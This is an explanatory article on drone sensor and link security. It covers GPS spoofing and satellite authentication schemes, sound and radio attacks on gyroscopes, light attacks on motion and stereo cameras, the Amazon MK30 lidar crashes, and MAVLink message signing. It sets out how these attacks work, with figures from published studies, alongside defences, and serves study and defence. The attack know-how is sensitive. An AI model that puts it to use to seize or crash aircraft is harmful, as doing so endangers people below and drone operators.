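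In *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*, Kerns, Shepard and colleagues (2014) count a drone as captured once the attacker can eventually dictate its estimates of position and velocity. Deceiving the satellite receiver is not enough if the drone's state estimator keeps rejecting the receiver's readings. They also distinguish covert from overt capture. A covert attacker tries not to set off alarms in the receiver, such as a check for excess interference or for a loss of lock on the signal's frequency (*Drones in Distress*, 2019). An overt attacker accepts the alarms, which may barely hinder the attack if the drone's software does not act on them.

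### The White Sands test

On 19 June 2012, a University of Texas team spoofed a flying drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. The target was the university's own unmodified Hornet Mini, a helicopter drone about 1.5 metres long and weighing about 4.5 kilograms. It resembled the drones that police forces used, and its Kalman filter combined satellite, inertial, compass and altimeter readings.

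The drone hovered on autopilot about 18 metres above a sandy basin, and the spoofer transmitted from a hilltop about 620 metres away. Shepard and colleagues report that the counterfeit signals captured the receiver at once. The team then altered the signals to indicate a false velocity and a matching change of position, and the flight controller moved the drone in the opposite direction to compensate. A safety pilot stood by to stop the drone from drifting out of control.

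In the last three captures, the team forced the Hornet Mini sharply downwards. Its filter used the altimeter rather than the satellite receiver to measure height, but it used the receiver's vertical velocity to predict the next height. When the false signal indicated a climb, the predicted height rose and the autopilot descended.

The altimeter corrected the prediction, but such corrections only limit the error. Suppose the false velocity is 1 metre per second upwards and the altimeter removes the error at a rate of half its size per second. The error grows until the two effects balance at 2 metres. A false velocity five times as large gives an error of 10 metres, which is more than half the altitude of a drone hovering at 18 metres. Measuring a quantity with an independent sensor therefore protects it only if no spoofed quantity is used to predict it.

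The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* calls the team's test the first known unequivocal demonstration that someone can commandeer a drone by spoofing GPS. The attackers had an advantage because they knew where the drone was and had a clear line of sight to it. *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012), Unmanned Systems Technology's report on the drone maker's part in the project, limits the result to an unprotected drone "in ideal conditions".

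### Why crashing a drone is easier than steering it

The earlier hovering example, in which the drone settled 2 metres west of its mark, assumed that every false reading was exactly 2 metres east of the drone's true position. An attacker has to know the true position at every moment to produce such readings.

Without that knowledge, the attacker can only transmit a position chosen in advance. Suppose the signal reports a fixed point 2 metres east of the position the drone is trying to hold. The drone moves west to correct the error, but the reading does not change. An autopilot that requests 1 metre per second for every metre of error would keep flying west at 2 metres per second and be 120 metres away after a minute. If the counterfeit signal also reports zero velocity, the velocity controller may tilt the drone further to reach the requested speed, making it accelerate. The inertial sensors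 measure this acceleration, and the estimator may reject the satellite readings for a time, but it cannot work without them for long.

The feedback loop is now open because the drone's movements no longer affect its measured position, and that is enough to cause a crash. To steer the drone, the attacker has to close the loop again by watching where it goes and adjusting the false signal in response. According to Shepard and colleagues, the attacker must know the drone's true position to within metres in real time, have a model of how the autopilot responds, and estimate the drone's intended path. In their tests at White Sands and at the university, they achieved control in three dimensions only for short periods.

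Ten years later, *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs* (Sathaye, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2022) tested whether spoofing alone could fully control popular commercial drones from DJI and Autel. The researchers transmitted over the air inside a controlled chamber, and an operator could change the false trajectory during the flight with a keyboard or joystick. The drones were still vulnerable, but taking them over completely required careful manipulation of the signals in real time. Some strategies were specific to one drone, partly because products differ in their software and in the vision sensors and other navigation aids they carry. Outdoors, the attacker would also have to track the drone from a distance and allow for wind.

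Making a drone crash or wander off is much easier than making it land intact somewhere else, and it is also more dangerous when people are below.

### The disputed capture of an American drone in 2011

The most famous claim of a drone stolen by spoofing describes the harder kind of attack. In December 2011, Iran displayed a largely intact RQ-170 Sentinel, a US surveillance drone that the CIA had been operating. An Iranian engineer said in an interview that Iran had jammed the command link, so the aircraft switched to autopilot and headed for its base in Afghanistan. The engineer said Iran then used false GPS coordinates to make it land in Iran.

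American officials did not confirm this account and said that the drone's operators had lost control of it. Shepard and colleagues consider the Iranian claims "highly questionable" because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals, which are extremely hard to spoof. Some experts suggested that Iran could have jammed those signals and spoofed the civil ones, but this would work only if the drone's software fell back on civil GPS. American aeronautical engineers also objected that the drone navigated mainly by its inertial sensors.

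No public evidence settles whether the claim is true. The good condition of the aircraft counts against a simple crash, but it fits several explanations, including a fault that left the drone gliding and a lost link followed by a rough automatic landing. The claim helped prompt the White Sands test, which showed that spoofing can bring down a civil drone over a short distance. The test provides little evidence of whether spoofing would work against a military aircraft with encrypted navigation.

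### Authenticating the satellites' messages

The most direct defence is to let receivers check that a signal comes from a real satellite. Shepard and colleagues urged the United States to fund this for GPS in 2012. Europe's Galileo was the first to offer it, and the systems stood as follows in late 2026:

| Scheme | What a receiver can check | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Galileo OSNMA | The content of the navigation message | Operational since 24 July 2025 |
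| Galileo Signal Authentication Service | The measured range, on one Galileo signal | First position fixes in September 2026, validation planned for 2027 |
| Authentication of civil GPS signals | Message and range | Requirements and strategy under development in April 2026 |
| Chimera, a US experiment | Message and range together | On a test satellite launched in August 2025 |

Galileo's Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) publishes each key only after the data it authenticates. Satellites broadcast to everyone, so if receivers shared a secret key in advance, any receiver that could check a signature could also forge one. According to Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation*, the satellite sends the navigation data in one 30-second block, a short authentication tag in the next and the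 key for checking the tag in the one after that. By the time an attacker learns the key, a message forged with it is out of date.

The keys also form a chain:

**earlier key = one-way function (later key)**

A receiver can check a newly published key by running the function on it and confirming that it leads back to a key the receiver has already verified. Because the function can't be run in reverse, nobody can work out the next key before the satellites release it.

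Galileo's authentication scheme, OSNMA, works only if the receiver's clock is roughly correct. The receiver compares the time in the Galileo signal with its own clock and rejects the signal if they differ by more than a set limit, typically 30 seconds. Wang and colleagues deceived two commercial and two software receivers that supported OSNMA, without breaking the cryptography, by also changing the receivers' time reference to match the false time in the signal. Some receivers get their time from a network server or host computer over a poorly protected connection, so an attacker targeting a drone this way would need access to a network or the companion computer as well as being within radio range. A protected time source would prevent this attack.

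Manufacturers are adopting OSNMA fairly quickly. All trucks and buses newly registered in the EU since December 2025 must have a tachograph that supports it, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). Wang and colleagues list drones among the uses of receivers that already include it. OSNMA lets a receiver recognise navigation data that fail the check, but the Service Centre says it neither prevents spoofing nor protects against jamming.

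### Why delayed genuine signals can pass the check

A receiver calculates its position from the content of the satellites' messages and their arrival times, but OSNMA authenticates only the content. An attacker can receive genuine signals near the drone and retransmit them with a slightly different delay for each satellite. The messages are still authentic, but the drone calculates a false position from their altered arrival times.

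Motallebighomi and colleagues demonstrated this in real time. Their system added less than 24 milliseconds of delay, far less than the wait for a key, and made receivers compute positions up to about 4,000 kilometres from the true one. It also simulated a 2.43-kilometre journey around a reservoir 6 kilometres away. The experiment showed that unaltered messages can produce a false position. It did not test whether authentication would detect the attack, because neither of the two receivers, one commercial and one built in software, checked signatures. The conclusion that authentication would not detect it is based on the short delay.

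The researchers also assumed a receiver with no other protection against spoofing. Delaying all satellite signals by 24 milliseconds does not change the computed position but shifts the receiver's clock by the same amount. A receiver that had been tracking genuine signals could detect this shift, because even a cheap quartz clock that gains a microsecond every second would need more than six hours to drift that far. A receiver that has just been switched on has no earlier time from genuine signals to compare with.

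Galileo's next step is to authenticate the range itself. The Signal Authentication Service encrypts the code on one Galileo signal, so an attacker can't generate it in advance. Fernandez-Hernandez (2026), in *Beyond OSNMA*, a European Commission presentation, explains how a receiver uses it without holding any secret:

1. Before operation, the receiver downloads locked copies of short stretches of the code.
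2. During operation, it records a few tens of milliseconds of the satellite signal.
3. When OSNMA publishes the next key, the receiver unlocks the matching copy.
4. If the copy matches the recording, the receiver accepts the range as authentic.

In the presentation's example, the receiver does this every 30 seconds. A drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 450 metres in that time, so it needs another way to detect a false position between checks. It also needs an antenna and receiver for an extra frequency band. An attacker could still try to relay the whole encrypted signal, which is probably why the Commission's prototype receiver also checks for replayed signals, unusual signal strength and inconsistent measurements.

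On 16 September 2026, five Galileo satellites broadcast the encrypted signal for two hours, and receivers in the Netherlands and at the Jammertest exercise in Norway computed their positions from it. ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* calls this the first such fix outside the laboratory.

GPS is further behind on authentication. *DOT Liaisons to the GPS Enterprise* (Hansen and Skalski, 2026) presented the US Department of Transportation's plans in April 2026. One part would add authentication of both message and range to the newer civil signals, L1C, L2C and L5. The other would authenticate the openly broadcast navigation data through a separate channel. At the time, the older L1 C/A signal was the fully operational civil signal, and L2C was still pre-operational (U.S. Space Force, 2026). Drones that use only the older signal would therefore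 depend on the separate channel, which would authenticate the message but not the range.

The US military is also testing Chimera, a scheme that hides markers in the ranging code and reveals them later. It is meant to authenticate the orbit data and the measured range together (The Cipher Brief). Chimera is one of the features of NTS-3 (Inside GNSS), an experimental satellite that has been launched (SatNews, 2025) but cannot protect drones in service.

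### Checking the signal's strength, shape and direction

A receiver can look for physical signs of spoofing without any help from the satellites. A power meter can detect counterfeit signals that are much stronger than genuine ones should be. An attacker can avoid this by staying only slightly stronger, but then the genuine signal distorts what the receiver measures, and a second check can look for that distortion. Shepard and colleagues therefore regard the two checks as complementary. The distortion check is less reliable on a moving drone, because reflections from buildings and the ground distort the signal in much the same way.

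The direction of a signal is harder to fake, because genuine signals come from satellites spread across the sky, whereas a single spoofer sends all its counterfeits from one place. The signal-nulling antennas described earlier can detect this and cancel the counterfeits, if the drone is large enough to carry one. Hansen and Skalski note that the United States has removed such antennas from its list of controlled munitions, which makes them easier to sell for civil use. They add that ready-made products now suit some users.

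Two ordinary receivers a known distance apart can also reveal spoofing, because a single transmitter makes both compute the same position. *GNSS-WASP* (Tibaldo, Sathaye and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two receivers 50 metres apart, each with an error of up to 5 metres. Their computed positions should be 40 to 60 metres apart with genuine signals and 0 to 10 metres apart under this attack. On a small drone, the receivers can be only about half a metre apart, which is less than their ordinary errors, so the check suits a ship or a formation of drones that share their positions.

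### SemperFi: finding the genuine signal again

Most of these methods only raise an alarm, but a drone in the air still needs a position. SemperFi, a single-antenna receiver design, tries to recover the genuine signal masked by the counterfeit one. Against an abrupt attack, it relies on the state estimator, which detects a jump in the satellite-derived position without matching motion from the accelerometers. If the attack is gradual, it searches for a second, weaker copy of a satellite's signal.

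Finding two copies of a satellite signal proves that something is wrong but does not show which copy is false. To find out, SemperFi makes the drone fly a short manoeuvre that the attacker cannot predict. If the satellite position does not match the movement that the inertial sensors measure, the receiver is tracking the counterfeit. SemperFi then reconstructs the counterfeit signal, subtracts it from what the antenna receives and searches again. It repeats this until the estimator raises no alarm.

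Sathaye and colleagues tested the design with simulators, real drones and public recordings of spoofing attacks. In many scenarios a manoeuvre shorter than 100 metres was enough to identify the false signal, and in most cases the drone did not need to manoeuvre. On a small computer that a drone could carry, the receiver recovered the true location to an accuracy of 20 metres within 0.54 seconds. That is accurate enough to continue a survey or return to the right field, but not to land on a pad between buildings.

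The design assumes that the inertial sensors give accurate readings, but attacks on gyroscopes and accelerometers could corrupt those readings. It also does not address jamming. If noise completely masks the genuine signal, subtracting the counterfeit cannot recover it.

### When every receiver agrees on the same false position

Spaced receivers and test manoeuvres are both used to detect spoofing through inconsistencies, but the GNSS-WASP attack by Tibaldo and colleagues produces very little inconsistency. It uses at least four synchronized transmitters, each imitating one satellite from roughly the real satellite's direction. The arrival times then vary from place to place as they do with real satellites, and every receiver in the area computes a position shifted by nearly the same amount. A formation of drones therefore appears to keep its shape even though every drone is in the wrong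 place.

The inertial sensor readings are also consistent with the false position. When a drone moves 10 metres west, its false position moves about 10 metres west too, so a SemperFi manoeuvre reveals almost nothing. The feedback loop stays closed, but its coordinates are shifted. The attacker needs to know only the general area in which the drones are flying, which removes much of the difficulty of steering seen at White Sands.

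The false positions are not perfectly consistent, because the transmitters are much nearer than the satellites. In hardware tests 1,000 metres from the centre of the attack, two receivers about 10 metres apart kept their apparent separation to within 0.97 metres on average, which is within the normal noise of a civil receiver. In simulations with four receivers at the corners of a 100-metre square, the attack mostly escaped detection over more than a square kilometre when receiver noise was 1 metre, and over about a quarter of a square kilometre when it was 0.3 metres. The alarm in these simulations was already sensitive, with one false alarm in 512 measurements, or about one every 51 seconds at ten measurements a second.

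Nobody has shown the attack working on flying drones. The team connected its equipment to the receivers by cable, because transmitting false satellite signals outdoors is illegal and could cause harm. Synchronization was also fragile, and the clocks drifted on a warm summer day. In one comparison, the average position error rose from about 2 metres to 49 metres. This attack is more plausible for a well-funded organisation than for an individual.

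Tibaldo and colleagues also tested ways of catching it, all of which exploit the small remaining inconsistency:

- **Averaging over one second.** Random noise shrinks and the attack's bias stands out more clearly. A drone at 15 metres per second flies 15 metres in that time, and at high speed the delay may be unacceptable.
- **Adding up small deviations over time.** This method, known as CUSUM, detected the attack better than averaging. The bias changes as drones and satellites move, however, so the deviations can cancel, and reflections in a city can cause false alarms.
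- **Spacing receivers widely.** The bias differs more between distant points. For small drones this means flying in formation and sharing data over links that the attacker might also jam.
- **Leaving the area.** The position jumps once at the boundary, and an isolated jump may pass for noise. The attacker can also move the affected area along with the drones.

Such tests are limited because they compare satellite-derived positions with one another or with inertial sensors, which measure only changes in motion. If all the positions have shifted together, the comparison has no fixed reference on the ground to reveal the error.

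Tibaldo and colleagues accept that even a perfect imitation of the satellite signals would fail against a drone with another trusted source of position, provided that source is accurate enough. A camera with a map can be such a source because it works out the drone's position from the ground below. The building-matching method described earlier could expose a displacement of several hundred metres but not one of 5 metres. Using such a method only after satellite navigation is lost would not help against spoofing, because a spoofed receiver never reports the loss. The camera has to run throughout the flight, and the software has to keep comparing its position with the satellite position.

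## False readings from gyroscopes, range sensors and motion cameras

Cameras and inertial sensors are the main check on a false satellite position, but an attacker can disturb them too, without touching the drone's software. The flight controller then responds to the false readings as if they were correct. Sound can shake the moving parts of a gyroscope, and radio noise can scramble its data on the way to the flight controller. Light can make a camera measure an obstacle or a movement that isn't there.

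### Why a false rotation is worse than a false position

The rate controller acts on the gyroscope's reading within milliseconds. If the gyroscope of a drone hovering level starts to falsely report a roll to the right at 90 degrees per second, the rate controller rolls the drone left until the reading returns to zero. By then the drone is actually rolling left at 90 degrees per second. About a second later it is on its side, and none of its thrust holds it up. The state estimator uses the same readings, so it may still estimate that the drone is close to level.

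The accelerometer helps the estimator correct slow errors in attitude. But it also registers the drone's own accelerations and vibrations, so the estimator can't rely on it to correct an error this fast.

A drone that receives a false satellite position stays level, so the pilot or a fail-safe often has time to act. A false gyroscope reading leaves about a second to respond, and most fail-safes are useless against it because hovering, returning home and landing all depend on the gyroscope.

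### Sound and the small gyroscope

Drones use MEMS (micro-electro-mechanical systems) gyroscopes, which are chips containing a tiny mass on springs. The chip drives the mass back and forth along a line. When the chip rotates, the mass also swings sideways:

**sideways acceleration = 2 × speed of the mass × rate of rotation**

The chip measures the sideways movement and converts it into a rate of rotation. But the mass and springs have a resonant frequency, at which small repeated pushes build up into a large movement. Loud sound at that frequency can move the mass sideways even when the drone is not rotating.

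This vibration is far faster than any rotation of the drone, but the chip can record it as a slow one because it measures at intervals. If something vibrates 101 times a second and the chip samples it 100 times a second, it completes slightly more than one cycle between samples, and the samples trace a slow wave of one cycle per second. Engineers call this aliasing. *Un-Rocking Drones* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2023) shows a typical signal path in which the digital filter comes after the sampling. By then the false signal may look like a slow, genuine rotation, so the filter may not remove it.

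*Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (Son, Shin and colleagues, 2015) tested 15 types of gyroscope from four manufacturers with an ordinary loudspeaker 10 centimetres away. Seven types resonated, some at audible pitches and others above human hearing. In the worst case, the readings varied 31 times as much as in silence. Some of the other eight may also be vulnerable, because manufacturers list resonant frequencies for five of them that the test did not detect.

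The team then attached a speaker to two self-built drones, again 10 centimetres from the gyroscope, and turned on the sound during flight. One drone lost control and crashed in all 20 trials. Its software used the raw readings without checking them, and the motor commands swung between their minimum and maximum. The other drone flew normally. Its gyroscope resonated only around the vertical axis, and the compass also measures the direction the drone points as it turns around that axis.

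An attacker would rarely be able to fix a speaker to the target. Son and colleagues used the quietest sound that brought the drone down to calculate a range of 17 centimetres for their own speaker and about 38 metres for a powerful long-range loudspeaker, but nobody tested the 38-metre range in flight. The calculation allows for the sound spreading out but not for the air absorbing it, and absorption is stronger at high pitches. The attacker would also have to keep a narrow beam of sound on a moving aircraft.

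### Radio noise on the sensor's wiring

A gyroscope sends its readings to the processor as a digital signal, in which a high voltage stands for 1 and a low voltage for 0. The circuit board can act as an unintended antenna, so a strong radio wave can add voltage to the signal. This changes some digits and disturbs the clock pulses that set when the processor reads each one. The processor then receives meaningless readings or no new ones.

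In *Paralyzing Drones via EMI Signal Injection on Sensory Communication Channels* (2023), Jang, Cho and colleagues tested electromagnetic interference (EMI) on five circuit boards and six inertial sensors. The most damaging frequency depended mainly on the board and hardly at all on the sensor. Replacing a vulnerable gyroscope with another model therefore doesn't protect against this attack, although it does protect against sound. The interference also corrupted the accelerometer, compass and barometer readings at the same time.

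The team flight-tested a self-built drone in a frame that let it hover and rotate without crashing. Interference from up to 2.4 metres away made the motors run erratically, and some briefly stopped. The team logged data every 25 milliseconds, and the motor commands went wrong within one interval of the sensor readings doing so, which is ten passes of an inner loop running 400 times a second.

In a simulation with the PX4 autopilot, a drone hovering at 5.61 metres hit the ground in 1.07 seconds. An object dropped from that height takes the same time, so the motors produced essentially no lift.

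Commercial boards were much harder to disturb. The Pixhawk 4, a flight controller often used with PX4, needed 47 times as much power as the hobby boards, and the board from a DJI Mavic Pro needed 98 times as much. Jang and colleagues attribute the difference to the interference standards that commercial products must meet. The DJI figure is less direct because the team could measure the voltage on the board's wiring but could not read the sensor values at the same time.

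Disturbing the Pixhawk 4 from half a metre took 100 watts. Based on antenna simulations, Jang and colleagues estimate that doing so from 100 metres would take 148 kilowatts for the Pixhawk and 311 kilowatts for the DJI board. These estimates may be far too low, because if the required power grows with the square of the distance, an attack that takes 100 watts at half a metre would take 4,000 kilowatts at 100 metres.

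The team did not attack a commercial drone in free flight. *Restrictions on EMI attacks on commercial drones*, a note on the same experiments, explains that radio regulations confined the high-power tests to a shielded chamber, which also blocked satellite signals. To hover, the Pixhawk drone needed those signals and the DJI drone needed at least 15 metres of height.

### Shielding, damping and sampling

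A simple barrier can weaken a sound attack on a gyroscope. Son and colleagues tested paper, acrylic, aluminium and foam between the speaker and the gyroscope, and all four worked about equally well. The disturbance fell to 24% and 16% of its original level on the two axes that tip the drone over, and to 60% on the vertical axis. In their simulation, the motor commands still reached full swing at 37% of the original disturbance, so the barrier would probably have prevented the worst effect at the loudness tested. Because sound pressure is inversely proportional to distance, a reduction to 24% would also cut the attack's calculated range from 38 metres to about 9 metres.

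Enclosing the gyroscope can trap heat and affect other sensors. A list of vulnerable chips does not show which products are vulnerable, because that also depends on how the gyroscope is enclosed. Son and colleagues argue that a phone with one of the affected gyroscopes would be safe because of its tight casing.

Soft mounts can reduce the vibration that reaches the chip through the drone's frame, but not the sound that arrives through the air. An analogue filter before the sampler removes fast vibration that would otherwise become a slow false signal. Sampling at slightly irregular times spreads the false signal into random noise, which does less harm than a steady error. Manufacturers can also add a second gyroscope structure that responds only to the resonance, so that the software can subtract its output from the main reading.

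None of these sampling changes stops radio noise on the wiring, because the corruption happens after the sensor has produced its reading. Metal shielding can stop it if placed correctly. Jang and colleagues found that readings were still corrupted when they wrapped foil around the sensor and its wires, but foil over part of the control board protected the readings even with a weak transmitter 3 centimetres away. On a drone, metal around the board can trap heat, block the radios and disturb the compass. Designers can also reduce the corruption with better filtering and layouts that keep sensitive tracks away from sources of interference.

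### Moving patterns under a motion camera

A downward-facing motion camera tracks features on the ground, such as cracks or leaves, from one image to the next. The software multiplies their apparent motion by the drone's height:

**speed over the ground = height × angular speed of the ground across the view**

If a drone is 2 metres above the ground and features move across its camera's view at 0.25 radians (about 14 degrees) per second, the software calculates that the drone is moving at 0.5 metres per second. *Drones security and Privacy*, a set of University of Padua lecture slides, notes that this calculation assumes the ground is stationary. If an attacker moves the visible pattern east at 0.5 metres per second, the software calculates that the drone is drifting west. The flight controller then flies the drone east to correct the drift, and the image becomes still once the drone is following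 the pattern.

In *Controlling UAVs with Sensor Input Spoofing Attacks*, Davidson, Wu and colleagues (2016) misled two consumer drones, the AR.Drone 2.0 and an ArduCopter, this way and used simulation to study how much influence an attacker could gain. The aircraft stays level under this attack, so a pilot may have time to notice the drift and correct it. The aircraft can still hit a wall, however, and drones often depend on motion cameras indoors, where satellite signals are weak.

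The attack works best close to the ground. A pattern that fills the camera's view at 2 metres fills only a sixteenth of it at 8 metres. *DoubleStar* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier work on steering drones through their sensors as limited to indoor tests at 3 metres or less.

Davidson and colleagues also proposed a defence based on RANSAC (random sample consensus). The software repeatedly picks a few features, calculates the motion they imply and counts how many other features agree. It keeps the motion with the most support and ignores features that don't fit. This works well if the attacker controls a small part of the view. If most of the visible features move together, the software can choose the false motion, so a drone is harder to protect over a plain floor with few features.

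### False obstacles in a stereo camera

Many drones avoid obstacles with a stereo camera, which has two lenses a fixed distance apart. A nearby object appears in noticeably different positions in the two images, while a distant one hardly shifts:

**distance = focal length × spacing of the lenses ÷ shift between the images**

In a stereo camera with lenses 12 centimetres apart and a focal length equivalent to 500 pixels, an object 10 metres away shifts by 6 pixels between the two images, and an object 1 metre away shifts by 60. To measure this shift, the software must match points in one image to points in the other. If strong light creates a bright spot in each image, 60 pixels apart, and the software matches them, it calculates that there is an obstacle 1 metre ahead when there is only empty air.

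Zhou and colleagues used projected light to make a DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2 detect false obstacles, without access to its software or images. The obstacles appeared to be 0.5 to 16 metres from the drone, and the attack worked from up to 15 metres away at night and 8 metres by day. However, the drone reacts only to obstacles closer than 6 metres. At the team's standard brightness, the light could create an obstacle that close from up to 13 metres away at night and 7 metres by day.

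When the team aimed the light at the flying drone from 7 metres, the drone braked and hovered even though the pilot was commanding it forward, because obstacle avoidance overrides the pilot. In a mode that steers around obstacles automatically, the drone drifted off its path. Stopping in mid-air is much less dangerous than tumbling. It would be worse if a real obstacle appeared to be far away, and the team showed in simulation that this could make a drone keep flying towards it.

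The attack worked in rain, snow and wind, with the drone flying at 1 metre per second and 2 to 3 metres above the ground. It could fail at higher speeds or altitudes, or in ambient light above 4,000 lux. Direct sunlight can reach 100,000 lux, so a delivery drone is a poor target when cruising in full sun and more exposed when landing at dusk.

### Whether current drones are affected

The drones in these four studies are several years old, so the results do not show which current models are vulnerable. New drones still use vibrating gyroscopes, digital wiring and cameras, so the physical effects remain. But a different casing, circuit board or combination of sensors can change the outcome, as with the drone that was unaffected in the sound test.

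Recent literature doesn't settle the matter. Rout and Kumar (2025) observe in *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* that surveys of drone security often fail to match particular attacks with the defences against them. An operator who wants to know about a specific aircraft would need its manufacturer's test results.

### The Amazon crashes and the value of a second sensor

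A false range reading can make a drone crash even without an attacker. On 16 December 2024, an Amazon MK30 delivery drone was about to land at the company's test range in Oregon when it cut power to its six propellers 66 metres above the ground. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 56 metres, according to The Star's *Amazon removed backup landing sensors before drone crashes* (2025).

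The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the probable cause of an Amazon MK30 drone accident was a wrong altitude indication from a recent software update, according to RecallCheck's copy of the accident record, *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), Claims Journal's reprint of Bloomberg's reporting on NTSB documents, says the update made the drones' lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, more easily confused by rain. The sensors indicated that the drones had landed, so the software stopped the motors.

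The Star describes light rain at the time of the crashes, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. Both accounts include a software update and a false altitude, which are enough to explain the crashes with or without rain.

According to FLYING, Amazon suspended its drone deliveries in January 2025 to deal with dust that was interfering with the altitude sensors in Arizona, and resumed them in April. Amazon said that the crashes were not the "primary reason" for the suspension.

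Amazon's previous model, the MK27, had two metal prongs underneath that were pressed in on landing, as Futurism's *Droning On* describes. The MK30 lacks these "squat switches", and people familiar with the crashes told Bloomberg that their absence probably contributed. Amazon called the reporting misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. It also said that the MK30 uses multiple sensor inputs to prevent such errors and is safer than earlier models, according to 24 Канал's *Дрони доставки Amazon раптово розбилися, переплутавши дощ із землею*.

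Amazon is right that nobody has shown the switches would have prevented the crashes. They would have helped only if the software required both the lidar and a switch to indicate a landing before it stopped the motors. Under that rule, a false lidar reading at 66 metres alone would not have stopped the motors. But a jammed switch could leave the propellers turning after a real landing, when people may be nearby.

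A barometer could also have contradicted the lidar. Air pressure falls by about 12 pascals per metre near the ground, so a drone at 66 metres should measure nearly 800 pascals less than it did at take-off, a difference far larger than a barometer's usual error. It is unclear from the NTSB's stated cause whether the MK30's software made such a comparison.

### Choosing sensors that fail for different reasons

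A second sensor adds little protection if the same thing can mislead both. Suppose each of two sensors gives a false landing signal once in 1,000 flights. If their faults are independent, both are wrong together once in a million flights. If a tenth of the faults come from a shared cause, such as dust or a bad update, both are wrong together about once in 10,000 flights, a hundred times as often. The two MK30s failed within four minutes of each other, and a second lidar running the same software would probably have given the same false reading.

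An attacker can deliberately make two sensing methods fail for the same reason. Zhou and colleagues tested a depth camera that combined stereo images with a projected infrared pattern, and the false obstacle still appeared, probably because the attacking light washed out the pattern. The two methods work differently, but both need a clear view of the scene. Zhou and colleagues expect the attack to be less successful when the camera works alongside lidar, radar or sound-based sensors. MAGICC Lab's *fault detection* describes early work on finding faults in a laser height sensor by comparing its readings with those from a camera and inertial sensors.

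The sensors also need separate wiring, since radio noise on a shared board can corrupt a gyroscope, accelerometer and barometer together. Rotation is the hardest quantity to back up. A compass can replace a gyroscope's heading, as in the sound test, but few other sensors on a small drone can measure roll and pitch fast enough for the inner control loop. Software that cross-checks the sensors has the same time limit. According to Jang and colleagues, one published recovery method needs 0.575 seconds to detect an attack, during which a drone without lift falls about 1.6 metres.

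## Forged commands, false identities and altered software

Accurate sensors cannot protect a drone that accepts forged commands. An attacker can forge any message that the recipient accepts without proof of who sent it, including commands, Remote ID broadcasts, weather forecasts and software updates.

### Encryption, authentication and replay protection

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Authentication shows that the sender holds a particular key and that nobody has changed the message since it was sent.

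Encryption alone does not stop forged commands. Many ciphers combine each bit of a message with a secret bit, so flipping a bit of the encrypted message flips the same bit of the decrypted one. An attacker who knows where the target height sits in a message could change that height without reading the message. Weak encryption may not keep the message secret either. Sharifi and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers injected commands into a drone over a Wi-Fi link that used an outdated, easily broken cipher.

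A checksum doesn't help either. It is a short number calculated from the message to reveal accidental damage, and a forger can calculate it too. An authentication tag also depends on a secret:

**tag = one-way function (secret key, message, time)**

The recipient repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and rejects the message if the tags differ. The time is there to prevent replay. Without it, an attacker could record a genuine order to land and resend it later, and the tag would still be correct.

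A digital signature does the same job with two keys. The sender signs with a private key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key, which cannot produce signatures. Signatures suit broadcasts and software updates, which have many recipients, but they are longer than tags and take more computation.

### MAVLink's optional signature

PX4 and ArduPilot exchange messages with ground stations and companion computers through MAVLink, an open protocol. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) notes that MAVLink messages can set a drone's mission, geofence and home position. A forged home position is especially dangerous because the drone would fly there the next time it lost its command link.

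MAVLink 1 has neither encryption nor authentication, as *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026) explains. MAVLink 2 still has no encryption but offers optional signing, which, despite the name, uses a shared secret key rather than a private and a public one. According to MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)*, signing adds 13 bytes to each message:

- 1 byte identifies the link.
- 6 bytes give the time, in steps of 10 microseconds since the start of 2015.
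- 6 bytes hold the tag, cut from a longer result of the one-way function SHA-256.

A 6-byte tag has about 281 trillion possible values. A telemetry radio running at 250 kilobits per second can carry at most about 1,250 signed messages a second, so trying every value over the air would take some 7,000 years. Guessing the key may be easier. MAVLink lets an operator generate the key from a typed phrase, and an attacker who has recorded one signed message can test likely phrases on a fast computer without transmitting anything. A randomly generated 32-byte key prevents this.

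The recipient rejects a message if its timestamp is earlier than that of the previous message from the same source on the same link, or more than a minute behind the recipient's clock. Replaying a recorded order to land therefore fails once a newer message has arrived.

This protection is weaker just after a restart. PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* explains that the autopilot saves the time when someone sets a key or shuts the drone down properly, but most users just pull out the battery. The saved time may then be weeks old. Until the autopilot gets the correct time, it might accept a command recorded on an earlier flight.

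### What signing leaves open

Anyone in range can still read signed messages, including the drone's position and mission. PX4 also accepts a few kinds of unsigned message, such as the regular signal showing that a device is present and status reports from the radio, because some equipment cannot sign. Warnings of nearby aircraft need no signature on a link set up for a traffic receiver, but PX4 requires one on other links, since otherwise anyone on the network could report fake aircraft for the drone to avoid.

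The ground station, autopilot, companion computer and camera all share one key. A valid tag proves only that a device with the key sent the message, so a compromised camera can send commands that appear to come from the ground station. The initial set-up is also vulnerable because the autopilot has nothing to check the first key against. PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments* warns that a stranger who can reach the drone first can install a key and lock out its owner.

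The PX4 project describes encrypting the whole link, for example with a suitable radio or a virtual private network, as an alternative to signing. If the encryption includes authentication, it protects everything on the link and relies on standard, reviewed cryptography. Experts audited MAVLink's signing protocol when it was drafted, but nobody has audited PX4's implementation. Authenticated encryption is therefore the better first step for an operator who can choose the radio. Signing adds protection on connections the radio does not cover, such as USB.

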